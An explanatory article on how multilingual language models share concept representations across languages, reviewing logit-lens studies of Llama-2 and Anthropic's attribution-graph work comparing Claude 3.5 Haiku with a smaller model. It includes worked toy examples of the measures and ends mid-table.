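# How language-independent concept representations change with model size

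## What does it mean for a model to represent a concept independently of language?

A multilingual language model, trained on text in many languages, can represent a concept once for use in every language or separately for each. A representation is language-independent when it stands for a concept and plays the same role in every language. Researchers want to know how far models rely on such representations, and whether larger models rely on them more. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reported that one of the company's models shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model does. Later studies of other models have had mixed results.

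A user might ask a model for the opposite of "small" in English, "petit" in French or "小" in Chinese, and the correct answers are "large", "grand" and "大". At one extreme, the model has a separate set of concepts for each language, which Anthropic pictures as a "French Claude" and a "Chinese Claude" running side by side. The model then represents smallness and opposites separately in French, with a separate process for producing "grand", and nothing it learns from French text helps it in Chinese. At the other extreme, all languages share one set of concepts. The model converts the words into these concepts, finds the opposite by the same process in every language, and converts the result into the language of the question.

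Real models fall somewhere between fully shared and fully language-specific representations, probably in different places for different kinds of knowledge. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) argues that the useful question is when a model shares computation between languages, since there is good evidence of both shared and language-specific parts. For example, English changes "run" to "runs" to match the subject and Chinese does not, so a model may have no computation for that operation to share between the two languages.

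### Tokens, layers and latents

A model works on tokens: words, pieces of words and single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Llama-2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. For each token in the prompt the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers), and each of its layers then adds something to that vector. The vector at any stage is a latent, or hidden state. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, write the step from one layer to the next as

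h_i^(j) = h_i^(j−1) + f_j(h_1^(j−1), …, h_i^(j−1))

where *i* is the position of the token, *j* is the layer, and f_j is what that layer has learned to compute from the token and everything before it. Inside f_j, attention moves information between positions and a feed-forward network (MLP) processes each position by itself. The smallest Llama-2 has 32 layers and latents of 4,096 numbers; the largest has 80 layers and latents of 8,192.

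A model's first layers process the input tokens, for instance by combining the fragments of a split word, and its last layers determine the output token. Most claims about language-independent concepts are about the middle layers.

### Features, dictionaries and attribution graphs

Looking for a single neuron that responds to a concept in every language is a poor way to find shared concepts, because a typical MLP neuron responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. A neuron that is active on both an English text and a Chinese one may therefore be responding to something different in each.

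Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the latents that respond to one recognisable property. To find them they train a second, simpler network on the latents of the first. The commonest kind is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which works in two steps:

a = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + … + b_dec

The first line turns a latent *h* into a long list of activations *a*, nearly all of them zero. The second rebuilds the latent by adding up the directions d_1, d_2 and so on, each in proportion to its activation. Training pushes the rebuilt ĥ towards *h* while keeping few features active. The SAEs that Bogdanov and Huang (2026) trained for *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* have between 8,192 and 12,288 features and let at most 128 of them be active at once. The rebuilding is never exact, and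 as Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, point out, no analysis of features can reach whatever the dictionary leaves out. (Some papers call the features themselves "latents". Here a latent is always the model's own vector.)

An SAE describes what a latent contains at one layer, while a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) approximates the computation done by the MLPs. Each CLT feature takes the latent at one layer as input and helps rebuild the MLP outputs at that layer and later ones. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace a model's MLPs with these features to calculate how much each active feature contributed to each later one on a particular prompt. The result is an attribution graph, whose nodes are the input tokens, active features, candidate output tokens and error terms for what the CLT failed to rebuild. The weight of an edge from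 one feature to another is the first feature's activation times the strength of the connection between them. A full graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers keep only the parts that matter most for the output.

The resulting graph is a hypothesis about the model, because the CLT may compute the same output in a different way. The method also copies the model's attention patterns without explaining them, so a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. To test a graph, researchers suppress or replace a group of features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

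### The logit lens

An older and much cheaper method needs no dictionary. At the end of its computation, a model multiplies the last latent by its unembedding matrix *U*, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and turns the resulting scores (logits) into probabilities:

p = softmax(U h), that is, p_t = e^(z_t) / Σ_s e^(z_s), where z = U h

Most models also normalise *h* first. In 2020, the blogger nostalgebraist noticed that the same operation gives sensible words when applied to latents from earlier layers, and named it the logit lens in *interpreting GPT*. It probably works because each layer adds to the latent rather than replacing it, so directions tend to keep their meaning from layer to layer. Wendler and colleagues used the logit lens to show that the middle layers of Llama-2 favour English words even when the prompt and answer are in other languages.

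A toy example shows how the method works and what it misses. Suppose each latent has three numbers and the vocabulary has three tokens, with rows (2, 0, 0) for "large", (1, 1, 0) for "grand" and (0, 2, 0) for "大". A latent of (1.5, 0.5, 4) gives scores of 3, 2 and 1, which convert to probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%, so the latent looks English. But its largest number, 4, doesn't affect the scores, because every token's row has a zero in that position. Changing it to −4 would leave the probabilities the same, even though a later layer might use that number to determine the output language.

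The separation is less clean in a real model, but Wendler and colleagues found that most of a middle-layer latent in the largest Llama-2 lies outside the directions that score tokens. That part can hold context, intermediate calculations and information about the target language, none of which the method can detect.

The logit lens has other weaknesses. The directions in a latent drift somewhat between layers, and in some models they drift a lot. Belrose and colleagues found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, so they train a small correction for each layer. That correction is unsuitable for studying which language a latent represents, because it learns to reproduce the final output. If the output will be in French, the correction would turn the latent into French whatever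 it held before. Tokens can also be ambiguous. "An" is a word or word-piece in English, French and German, and *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) reports only "English" and "non-English" because Japanese and Chinese share so many characters.

### Counting the overlap

Once researchers have a dictionary of features, they can count how many are active in both a text and its translation. The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), also known as Jaccard similarity, which is the number of features active in both texts divided by the number active in either.

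Suppose an English paragraph activates features {3, 8, 15, 21, 40, 52} and its French translation activates {8, 15, 21, 40, 77, 90}. Four features are in both sets and eight are in at least one, so the intersection over union (IoU) is 4/8, or 0.5. A French paragraph on another subject activates {8, 40, 61, 64, 77, 95}. It shares two features with the English paragraph, out of ten in at least one set, so the IoU is 0.2. Those two features, 8 and 40, may respond to something as basic as a full stop. Only the excess over 0.2 is a sign that the model represents the shared meaning with the same features in both languages. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares scores for translations with scores for unrelated paragraphs.

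Numbers from different papers are hard to compare. Bogdanov and Huang also report a "shared fraction", the share of one text's active features that are also active in the other. In the example, the shared fraction is 4/6, or 67%, while the IoU is 0.5. (If both texts activate equally many features, a shared fraction of *s* corresponds to an IoU of *s*/(2 − *s*).) Papers also differ in which features they count as active. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) counts a feature as active on a token if its activation is above zero, while Lindsey and colleagues count a feature if it is active anywhere in a paragraph. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) also found that the IoU between translations goes up as the texts get longer.

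### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Statements such as "the model thinks in a universal language" or "the model thinks in English" can rest on any of three findings:

- The same features are active in several languages. IoU and similar counts test this.
- The latents look English. This is usually a reading from the logit lens.
- The features do the same work in each language. To test it, researchers have to change something inside the model and see what happens to the output.

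A feature that is active in two languages does not necessarily affect the model's output in the same way in both. Bogdanov and Huang had five small open models solve school maths problems in six languages. For features that were active in two languages on the same problem, they replaced the values in one language with those from the other. If the features were interchangeable, little should have changed. In Google's Gemma-3-4B, between 87% and 96% of active features were shared, depending on the layer, yet the swap changed the model's most likely next token in 18% to 63% of cases. Nobody could have predicted this from the overlap, though some of the effect may come from the solutions being worded differently, and the swap alters more than a hundred features at a time.

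Shared features do not have to resemble English. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained a 12-layer model on equal parts French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English. Its features were still most multilingual in the middle layers, as in models trained mostly on English.

A latent can also lean towards English without carrying any concept. Qian and Scherrer tested this by activation patching, which means copying a latent from one run of a model into another. They took the latent at the last token of a prompt for translation into English and wrote it into a run that was supposed to translate into a different language. At layer 16 of 34 in Gemma-3-4B, this switched the output to English, and a latent from an unrelated sentence worked equally well. Both raised the score for textual overlap with the correct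 English translation by 28.5 points over the unpatched run. The choice of source sentence mattered only from layer 17, so the latent at layer 16 conveyed which language to answer in but no detectable content from the sentence.

Whether a representation looks English also depends on how it is measured. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied the logit lens to a set of latents and also measured which language's typical region of the vector space the same latents lay closest to. In Llama-3.1, the logit lens gave English a large share, while position in the space favoured the language of the task. They had no ground truth to determine which result is closer to what the model does.

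The third claim is the strongest, and it is what "language-independent" should mean. *On the Similarity of Circuits Across Languages* (2024) gives a clear example from Gemma 2B, where a single direction in the latents marks whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural in both English and Spanish. Changing this direction flips the form of the verb that the model predicts. The latent carries grammatical number, so it doesn't have to resemble an English word.

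A feature must be active in two languages to do the same job in both, but counting such features misses different features that do corresponding jobs. For example, Lindsey and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that respond to an opening quotation mark in one particular language. The French and Chinese features are different, but each helps steer the answer into its own language. Script can also reduce overlap. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) cites a finding that writing the same words of a non-Latin language in Latin letters activates a largely different set of features.

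### Three meanings of "scale"

The claim that sharing grows with scale is also ambiguous. A bigger model may have more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), may have learned from more text, or may be newer, with a different design and mix of languages.

Differences in training data can produce a trend even when models are nearly the same size. Bayazit and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B, Aya-23-8B and Apertus-8B, which have about 7 or 8 billion parameters each. When the models translated between other languages, English competed strongly in the middle and later layers of Llama-2, less in Aya-23 and least in Apertus. Aya-23 and Apertus were trained on more multilingual data, which is a more likely cause than an extra billion parameters.

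The amount of training text matters separately from model size. Bayazit and colleagues also followed Apertus-8B and OLMo-2-7B through training, from about 210 billion to 4 trillion tokens. Between roughly 20% and 40% of the way through, the language signal in Apertus's late layers went from mixed to dominated by a single language on both of the study's measures, while the number of parameters stayed the same.

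To isolate the effect of parameter count, researchers need to compare models of the same family and generation that differ mainly in size. Otherwise, differences between families can hide the effect of size. Among the models Bogdanov and Huang tested, Llama-3.2-3B shared 4% to 6% of its active features between languages and Gemma-3-4B shared around 90%, while the 1.7B and 4B versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 gave very similar results. Llama-2 covers a much wider range of sizes within one family, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and Wendler and colleagues ran the logit lens on all three of its sizes.

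## What did the three sizes of Llama-2 show about English in the middle layers?

People were saying that multilingual models think in English before anyone had looked inside one to check. Wendler and colleagues quote a 2023 article in Estonia's ERR News about a machine that "thinks in English" and translates the conversation into Estonian at the last moment. The idea was plausible because researchers had already found that models do better in other languages if they first translate the question into English, and a model trained mostly on English text might do something similar internally.

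Wendler and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama-2 and found that the middle layers favoured English at all three sizes. They think the model works with concepts that lie closer to English than to other languages, rather than literally translating into English and back. They did not measure whether larger models share more between languages. Later papers sometimes cite the study for stronger claims than it makes.

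### Models, tasks and words

Llama-2's training text contains two trillion tokens, 89.7% of them English. German makes up only 0.17% and Chinese 0.13%, but those shares still amount to 3.4 billion and 2.6 billion tokens. The three models have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, with 32, 40 and 80 layers respectively.

Each model had to complete prompts with one obvious next word:

- In the translation task, the prompt gives four words with their translations, then a fifth word for the model to translate.
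- In the repetition task, the model sees four words, each followed by a copy of itself, and has to copy a fifth.
- In the cloze task, the model fills in a missing word, such as "flower" in a sentence about something that people often give as a gift and that grows in gardens. GPT-4 wrote the sentences in English, and the researchers translated them. Two solved examples come first.

The answers also had to belong clearly to one language. Chinese suited this best because many Chinese words are a single token. The researchers searched Llama-2's vocabulary for single-token Chinese words with a single-token English translation and kept 139 of them, mostly nouns. They translated these into German, French and Russian and dropped any word that starts with the same token as its English counterpart, as French "photographier" does with "photograph". That left 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words.

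At every layer, the researchers applied the logit lens to the latent at the last token of the prompt. They recorded the probabilities of the correct word in the target language and of its English translation. These two may not add up to 100%, since other tokens also receive some probability.

When the model could split a word in several ways, they added up the probabilities of every token that could begin it. "Flower" has eight such tokens, including "f" and "flow", while "花" has two, the character itself and the first byte of its computer encoding. This method slightly overstates the probability of English, because "f" could also begin "fire". That probably matters little, since the logit lens often shows the English word itself as the most likely token.

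### From "fleur" to "花"

The study's main example uses the 7B model. The prompt lists the French words for virtue, seat, snow and mountain with their Chinese translations, then "fleur" and an opening quotation mark where the Chinese word should go. The correct next token is "花".

The latent at that quotation mark starts as just the vector for a quotation mark. Attention then adds information from the earlier tokens, including "fleur" and the solved examples. In the early layers, the logit lens gives no sensible answer. It then begins to show "flower", an English word that is not in the prompt, and in the final layer "花" ranks highest.

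The averages over 353 prompts, which translate German, French and Russian words into Chinese, show the same pattern. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor the English one has noticeable probability. The English word's probability rises sharply around the middle layer and later declines. The Chinese word's probability grows slowly, overtakes the English word's, and then rises sharply in about the last five layers.

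The researchers also drew a map for the 70B model, placing each latent close to the tokens it makes likely. English tokens formed one cluster and Chinese tokens another, and the path from a German word to its Chinese translation went through the English cluster first. The clusters suggest that a latent raises the probability of a whole language as well as that of the correct word. This fits Qian and Scherrer's later finding of a general default to English and the Latin script in the middle layers of Gemma-3-4B. In translations from English into Norwegian Nynorsk, English function words such as "the" had about 1% of the probability at layer 16, 47% at layer 22 and 3% by the last layer.

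### Token energy

The logit lens shows which tokens a latent favours, but not how much of the latent has anything to do with tokens. Wendler and colleagues introduced a measure for this, which they call token energy. For a latent *h* it is the square root of

E(h)² = [ (1/v) ‖Ûh‖² / ‖h‖² ] ÷ [ (1/v²) ‖ÛÛᵀ‖²_F ]

where *v* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and Û is the unembedding matrix with every row scaled to length 1. The first bracket is the average squared cosine between the latent and the tokens. A cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so this average is high if the latent points along directions that tokens use. The second bracket is the same average for pairs of tokens. An energy of 1, or 100%, therefore means that the latent is as close to the tokens as a typical token is.

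In the earlier toy example, the rows were (2, 0, 0) for "large", (1, 1, 0) for "grand" and (0, 2, 0) for "大", and the latent was (1.5, 0.5, 4). The squared cosines between the latent and the three tokens are about 0.12, 0.11 and 0.01, which average 0.08. The average for pairs of tokens is 0.56. Dividing 0.08 by 0.56 and taking the square root gives a token energy of about 0.38. If the 4 becomes a 0, the scores for the three tokens stay the same, but the energy rises to 1.04 because the latent no longer contains anything irrelevant to the next token.

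The division is less clean in the 70B model because the token vectors span all 8,192 dimensions. However, they vary more in some directions than in others, and 54% of the principal components (the directions along which the vectors vary most) account for 80% of the variation. A latent can therefore lie mostly in directions that matter little for the next token, and token energy measures the extent to which it does.

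### Three phases in the 70B model

Putting these measurements together, Wendler and colleagues divided the 70B model's translations into Chinese into three phases:

| Layers | Entropy of the next-token prediction | Token energy | Favoured language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | neither |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises from 20% to 30% | Chinese |

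Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. Fourteen bits is equivalent to an even choice among about 16,000 tokens, close to the maximum of 15 bits for a vocabulary of 32,000. One or two bits is equivalent to an even choice among two to four tokens. So at around layer 40, the logit lens output changes from a very uncertain prediction to a confident one, usually in English.

The boundaries are approximate. Robert West, one of the researchers, says in the news article *Does Artificial Intelligence work in English?* that Chinese becomes more likely than English only in the last four to five layers, which would put the switch somewhat later than layer 71.

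Wendler and colleagues think the first phase prepares the input by combining tokens and words into larger units of meaning. The latent is then in what they call "input space" and isn't yet used to predict the next token. In the second phase it enters a "concept space", where it represents the meaning of the answer. In the third, the model turns the concept into a word of the target language and discards whatever isn't needed to predict the next token, which would explain the jump in token energy.

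### Concepts or translation?

Wendler and colleagues suggest that when the model translates "fleur" into Chinese, the middle-layer latent represents the concept of a flower, which lies closer to the English word than to the Chinese one. They expect the English word to be closer in a model trained on far more English than anything else. If the model were literally translating through English, it would turn "fleur" into "flower" and then work out the Chinese for "flower".

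A latent can look English this way without containing any information about language. Suppose each vector has two numbers, one for language (negative for English, positive for Chinese) and one for sweetness. Let the token "sweet" be (−0.28, 0.96) and its Chinese translation, "甜", be (0.8, 0.6). A latent of (0, 10) is high in sweetness and neutral in language. It gives "sweet" a score of 9.6 and "甜" a score of 6, which convert to probabilities of about 97% and 3%. If later layers turn the latent towards Chinese, to (8, 6), the score for "sweet" drops to 3.5 and the score for "甜" rises to 10, so the output is Chinese without the model ever having to pick an English word.

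These numbers are invented but follow a sketch in the study, which adds a third dimension for context and other information. In this sense English is still a pivot for Llama-2, but a semantic one, in that the concepts are biased towards English.

The main evidence for a concept space is the low token energy in the middle layers. A latent that simply encoded the English word "flower" should point strongly towards that token. In the study's appendix, the 70B model's token energy reaches roughly 40% when it translates German into English, about twice the level in the English phase of a translation into Chinese. So the middle-layer latent differs considerably from one that is about to produce an English word.

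Still, low token energy doesn't show what the rest of the latent contains. Token energy is about 20% in the first 40 layers too, where the researchers don't think the model has formed a concept yet. The study also didn't compare the latents for "fleur" and its German equivalent "Blume" to see whether both lead to the same representation of a flower. The measurements fit the concept space better than literal translation, but the experiments don't establish that the space is language-independent.

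### Why repeating a Chinese word is different

English also came first in most languages on the repetition task, even though copying a word shouldn't require its meaning. The researchers suggest that the model may need to reach the concept space to identify the task as copying.

English was less prominent than in the other tasks, and in Chinese the probability of the correct word rose alongside that of the English word, or even faster. Wendler and colleagues think tokenization may be responsible. All the Chinese words in the experiment are single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words. The model may be able to carry a single-token word straight through, but when it has to assemble a word from fragments, it may depend more on the concept and so pass closer to English.

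A smaller experiment with the 7B model makes this explanation less convincing. Only one of 99 Estonian words was a single token, so if tokenization were the cause, the model should have relied heavily on English for Estonian. On the repetition task, though, Estonian behaved most like Chinese, and the Estonian word was already more probable than the English one in the intermediate layers. Something other than tokenization must be involved, at least for Estonian.

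Translation into Estonian went through English, as it did for the other languages. The Estonian cloze task was too hard for the model, which never gave the correct word after its last layer. Its success rate for the correct Estonian word was slightly higher in the intermediate layers where the logit lens mostly showed English.

### Is there any difference between the sizes?

Wendler and colleagues report the same pattern on translation and cloze tasks at all three sizes, which span a tenfold range in parameters. English begins to rise about halfway through the model (around layer 16 in the 7B model, layer 20 in the 13B and layer 40 in the 70B), and the target language takes over near the end. The pattern could be specific to Llama-2, since *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) found that larger models in other families gave more weight to the prompt's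 own language in their middle layers.

Because the probabilities looked so similar, the researchers did their main geometric analysis, including the three phases, on the 70B model alone. The appendix plots token energy for all three sizes. In translation into Chinese, energy is around 25% to 30% in the 7B model, roughly 10% to 20% in the 13B model, and about 15% to 30% in the 70B model, so it doesn't rise or fall steadily with size. The levels aren't strictly comparable, because each model's energy depends on how its token vectors are arranged and how many dimensions they have.

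These results don't measure how much the models share between languages. The model that Harrasse and colleagues trained without any English shared features even though it didn't lean towards English. Qian and Scherrer also found that a latent can lean towards English without carrying any concept. To show that sharing grows with size, a study would have to compare what each model does with the same concept in different languages.

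Peng and Søgaard (2024), in *Concept Space Alignment in Multilingual LLMs*, made a similar comparison using the same three sizes of Llama-2 and other model families. They obtained vectors from the models for 4,397 nouns in seven languages. They used 3,000 of the nouns to calculate the rotation that best aligned each language's vectors with the English ones, then tested how often a word's nearest English neighbour was its translation.

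In Peng and Søgaard's tests, larger models in a family generally aligned languages better. But when they included the test words in calculating the rotation, to estimate the best possible alignment, the 13B version of Llama-2 scored highest, ahead of the 70B. Even a perfect score on this test would only mean that two languages arrange their concepts in the same way, perhaps in separate parts of the space. In a stricter test without the rotation, the 13B model matched 59% of French words to their English translations when the prompt asked for a one-word summary. These results are some evidence that alignment improves with size in these models, but Peng and Søgaard's work doesn't follow the latents through the middle layers.

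Later papers have sometimes read more into the original study than it showed. Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025), in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, cite it for the claim that Llama models translate French into English before Chinese and that this reduces quality. Wendler and colleagues argued against interpreting their results as literal translation. They never compared the quality of answers with and without an English phase, and they left the question of harmful bias to future work. Anthropic made the claim that sharing across languages increases with scale about its Claude models, and the original study does not support it.

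### Limits of the study

Llama-2 is a single model family, and its training data has an unusually high share of English. Wendler and colleagues found the same pattern in Mistral-7B, a model from another company, but they describe this as initial evidence. Their method needs access to a model's parameters, so they could say little about closed models.

The tasks are deliberately simple. Each has a one-word correct answer, nearly always a noun, and the researchers examine the model only at the point just before it produces that word. A model might behave differently when it writes a paragraph or answers a question about something specific to one culture, and the researchers call for tests on more varied tasks.

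The result also depends on the measure. Bayazit and colleagues classified the latents of Llama-2-7B by their position in the vector space and found that they were sometimes closest to English and sometimes to another language that wasn't in the prompt. They tested no model above 9 billion parameters, so it's unclear how much this measure and the logit lens would disagree in the 70B model.

The logit lens misses most of a middle-layer latent, and Wendler and colleagues acknowledge that they know little about how their proposed concept space is organised. To test whether that space exists, the same group used activation patching in *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024), starting with Llama-2-7B.

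## What did attribution graphs find in a larger and a smaller Claude model?

Lindsey and colleagues studied a different model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024 as its lightweight option. Their method, which is more detailed than the logit lens, used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 30 million features to draw attribution graphs for the same question in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same features appear in all three graphs, and changing those features changes the answer in all three languages.

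Anthropic also compared Haiku with one of its smaller models and found more overlap between languages in Haiku. Its claim that sharing increases with scale comes from this comparison of only two models, which differ in more than size.

### How Haiku finds the opposite of "small"

The English prompt is *The opposite of "small" is "*, and the French and Chinese prompts mean the same thing. Each ends with an opening quotation mark, so the next token should be the answer. Haiku predicts "large", "grand" and "大".

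Even a short prompt activates too many features to study one by one, so the researchers grouped features with related meanings and similar roles by hand. They divide the computation into three parts:

- The operation is finding an opposite. Shared features for antonyms become active in the middle layers, at the final quotation mark.
- The operand is "small". Shared features at the word "small", "petit" or "小" represent small size.
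- The output language is English, French or Chinese. Features that respond to an opening quotation mark in one particular language track it, along with other clues.

In the French prompt, "contraire" ("opposite") is split into two tokens, "contr" and "aire". The model combines them, and the whole word activates the shared antonym features. These features affect attention at the final token, where the concept of smallness at "petit" leads to features for saying "large". Those features are also shared, and they raise the scores of words for "large" in several languages. The French quotation-mark features activate other features for saying "large" in French, and the model picks "grand".

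Lindsey and colleagues call this representation language-independent because its features respond to text in many languages, and because 20 of the 27 features in the shared groups are active on all three prompts. Only 10 of the 27 remain in all three graphs after pruning, which removes features with little influence on the output. A feature can therefore be active in all three languages but matter to the answer in only one or two. Ten may be an undercount, since a feature that falls just below the cutoff in one language no longer qualifies. Neither number is an estimate of how much Haiku shares across languages overall, because the researchers counted only features they had already placed in the shared groups.

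The graphs show that features for "small" lead to features for "large", but not why. The antonym features seem to cause this step by changing which tokens the attention heads draw on, and a CLT graph can't show that. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as a kind of counterexample to their own method. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled part of the gap for the French prompt. An attention head decides how much one token draws on another by multiplying their latents together. If each latent is a sum of features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the head's score is a sum over pairs of features:

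score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (d_iᵀ W d_j) + terms for biases and rebuilding errors

Here a_i is the activation of a feature at the token that receives information, b_j is the activation of a feature at the token that supplies it, d_i and d_j are the directions of the two features, and W is a matrix the head has learned. Large terms in the sum show which pairs of features cause the head to connect the two tokens.

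Kamath and colleagues traced the step from "small" to "large" to a limited set of attention heads. When they suppressed the "opposite" features at the receiving token, "grand" became much less likely, and the model began to predict "petit" or similar words, such as "faible" ("weak"). This supports the role of these features in the original graph. But the experiment used only the French prompt, so it's unclear whether the same heads are responsible for this step in English and Chinese.

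### Changing the operation, the operand and the language

To test the graphs, Lindsey and colleagues changed features in Haiku itself:

| Experiment | Strength of the change | English prompt | French prompt | Chinese prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace antonym features with synonym features | −5× and +6× | "little" | "minuscule" | Chinese for "tiny" |
| Replace "small" features with "hot" features | −0.5× and +1.5× | "cold" | "froid" | Chinese for "cold" |
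| Replace the language features | −5× and +6× | "大" (switched to Chinese) | "big" (switched to English) | "grand" (switched to French) |

A strength of −5× sets a feature to minus five times its original activation, and a strength of +6× sets a new feature to six times its activation in the prompt it came from.

The synonym features came from an English prompt for a synonym of "small", and the "hot" features also came from an English prompt. These features still produced suitable words in French and Chinese. If Haiku had a separate set of concepts for each language, features from an English prompt should not have worked in the other languages.

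Replacing antonyms with synonyms also reduced the features for saying "large" to between 0% and 20% of their normal activation, as expected from the graphs. The researchers consider the change in the model's answer stronger evidence, because their method guarantees some of the feature changes.

The language experiment shows that the shared features can keep working when the output language changes. The features for saying "large" in the original language fell to 18–39% of their normal activation, while the shared features stayed at 65–119%. The model still produced the opposite of "small", but in another language.

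The main weakness is how strongly the features had to be activated in the synonym experiment. Lindsey and colleagues call the sixfold activation unnatural, and the answer changed only at about four times the normal level or above. The features may capture just part of how Haiku represents a request for a synonym, so the researchers would have to exaggerate that part to get an effect. Such strong activation might also produce the answer in a way that the model doesn't normally use. The experiment shows that these features can determine the operation in all three languages, but it's weaker evidence that they normally do. The operand experiment is stronger evidence of normal use, because 1.5 times the normal activation was enough.

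The fourfold threshold is about the same in all three languages, which is evidence of sharing. In another experiment on Haiku, the researchers changed the answer to a question about the capital of Texas by replacing the features for Texas with those for other places. The features for some places that are not US states had to be applied more strongly, perhaps because they fit less naturally into the computation. Synonym features from an English prompt don't need more strength in French or Chinese than in English, as they probably would if they fitted poorly into those languages.

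Lindsey and colleagues found a similar pattern in three more questions, about the colour of eggplants, the capital of Peru and the chemical symbol for gold. In each graph, they identified a few important features that are active in all three languages. These features made up 0.8% to 2.6% of the nodes but carried 10% to 58% of the paths to the answer. That is a large share for so few features, although at the low end 90% of the paths bypass them.

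All four questions are short, have one-word answers, and are cases where the method worked. The researchers say attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and describe their published examples as a biased sample. The examples show that Haiku does some language-independent computation, but not how common it is.

### Why English is still the default

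Haiku's shared features for saying "large" often have stronger direct connections to the English words "large" and "big" than to the corresponding words in other languages. To answer in French, the model relies more on features that specifically promote the French word.

An example with invented numbers shows how this makes English the default. Suppose the shared feature adds 3 to the score of "large" and 2 each to the scores of "grand" and "大". If nothing else affects the scores, the probabilities are about 58%, 21% and 21%, and the model answers in English without an English-specific feature. If a French-specific feature adds another 2 to "grand", the probabilities become about 24%, 67% and 9%, and the model answers in French.

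Unlike the French quotation-mark features, the English ones work mainly by suppressing features that would steer the answer away from English. Their direct effect on the features for saying "large" in English is weak and mixed. One of the suppressed features raises the score of "large" in Romance languages such as French and lowers it in other languages, especially English. Suppressing it allows the English default to take effect.

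Lindsey and colleagues use this to reconcile two groups of earlier findings. Some researchers had found features and neurons that work in many languages, while others had found that models favour English internally. Both can be true of Haiku, because its middle-layer features are shared across languages but connect most strongly to English words.

This might also explain why the logit lens showed English words in Llama-2. If a shared feature had stronger connections to English tokens, the logit lens would show English words even while the model was processing French or Chinese. That would fit Wendler and colleagues' idea of a concept space that lies closer to English. But Llama-2 is a different model, and nobody has shown that the English words come from features like Haiku's.

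Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether English would be the default in a model trained on a more even mix of languages. Harrasse and colleagues, using CLTs they trained independently, also found shared features followed by language-specific ones, so this arrangement is not unique to Claude.

### Comparing Haiku with a smaller model

The antonym experiments involve only Haiku. To estimate how much a model shares in general, and to compare two models, Lindsey and colleagues used a simpler test that doesn't need attribution graphs:

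1. They collected paragraphs on a wide range of topics, with French and Chinese translations written by Claude.
2. They recorded every feature that was active anywhere in each version of a paragraph.
3. For each paragraph, pair of languages and layer, they calculated the intersection over union (IoU) of the two sets of features.
4. They repeated the calculation for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages, as a baseline.

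Any overlap above the baseline should come from what the translations share, which is mostly their meaning but may also include names and numbers.

In both models, overlap is low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle, as expected if a model converts words into shared concepts and then back into words. But the published plots mark their scale only up to 0.3, so even where overlap is highest, most of the features active in either version are active in just one.

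Haiku has more overlap between languages than the smaller model. The difference is largest for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, the two pairs that don't share an alphabet. English and French overlap the most in both models, and the difference between the models is smaller for that pair.

This pattern is some evidence that Haiku's additional sharing is based on meaning. English and French have many words that are spelled alike, so a model could share features between them without recognising that two different-looking words mean the same thing. Similar spelling can explain little of the sharing between English and Chinese. But the smaller model might have learned less Chinese, in which case the gap would reflect its knowledge of Chinese more than its size.

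Anthropic's article accompanying the research paper says that Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as the smaller model does. This is the company's best-known figure for the comparison, but the paper's multilingual section plots the scores without giving the ratio. The article doesn't specify which languages or layers the ratio covers, or whether it accounts for the baseline.

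These choices can change the comparison considerably. Suppose the larger model has an IoU of 0.24 for translations, the smaller one has 0.15, and both have a baseline of 0.08. The larger model's score is 1.6 times the smaller one's before subtracting the baseline and 2.3 times after (0.16 versus 0.07). Either ratio could be used to say how much more one model shares, but only the second supports "more than twice".

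The article also says that "shared circuitry" increases with scale. This goes further than the measurement, because IoU doesn't test whether shared features play the same role in each language. In the antonym example, 20 features were active on all three prompts, but only 10 features remained in every pruned graph, so at most half of the 20 did.

### What differs besides size

Lindsey and colleagues call the smaller model "18L" in their plots and describe it as less capable than Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues, who used the same two models to develop the method, give some details:

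| | 18L | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Type of model | research model with pretraining only | production model |
| Number of layers | 18 | not given |
| Features in the largest CLT | 10 million | 30 million |
| Text used to train that CLT | about 3 billion tokens, pretraining data only | about 16 billion tokens, pretraining and fine-tuning data |
| Average active features per token | 88 | 235 |
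| Error in rebuilding the MLP outputs | about 11.5% | 21.7% |

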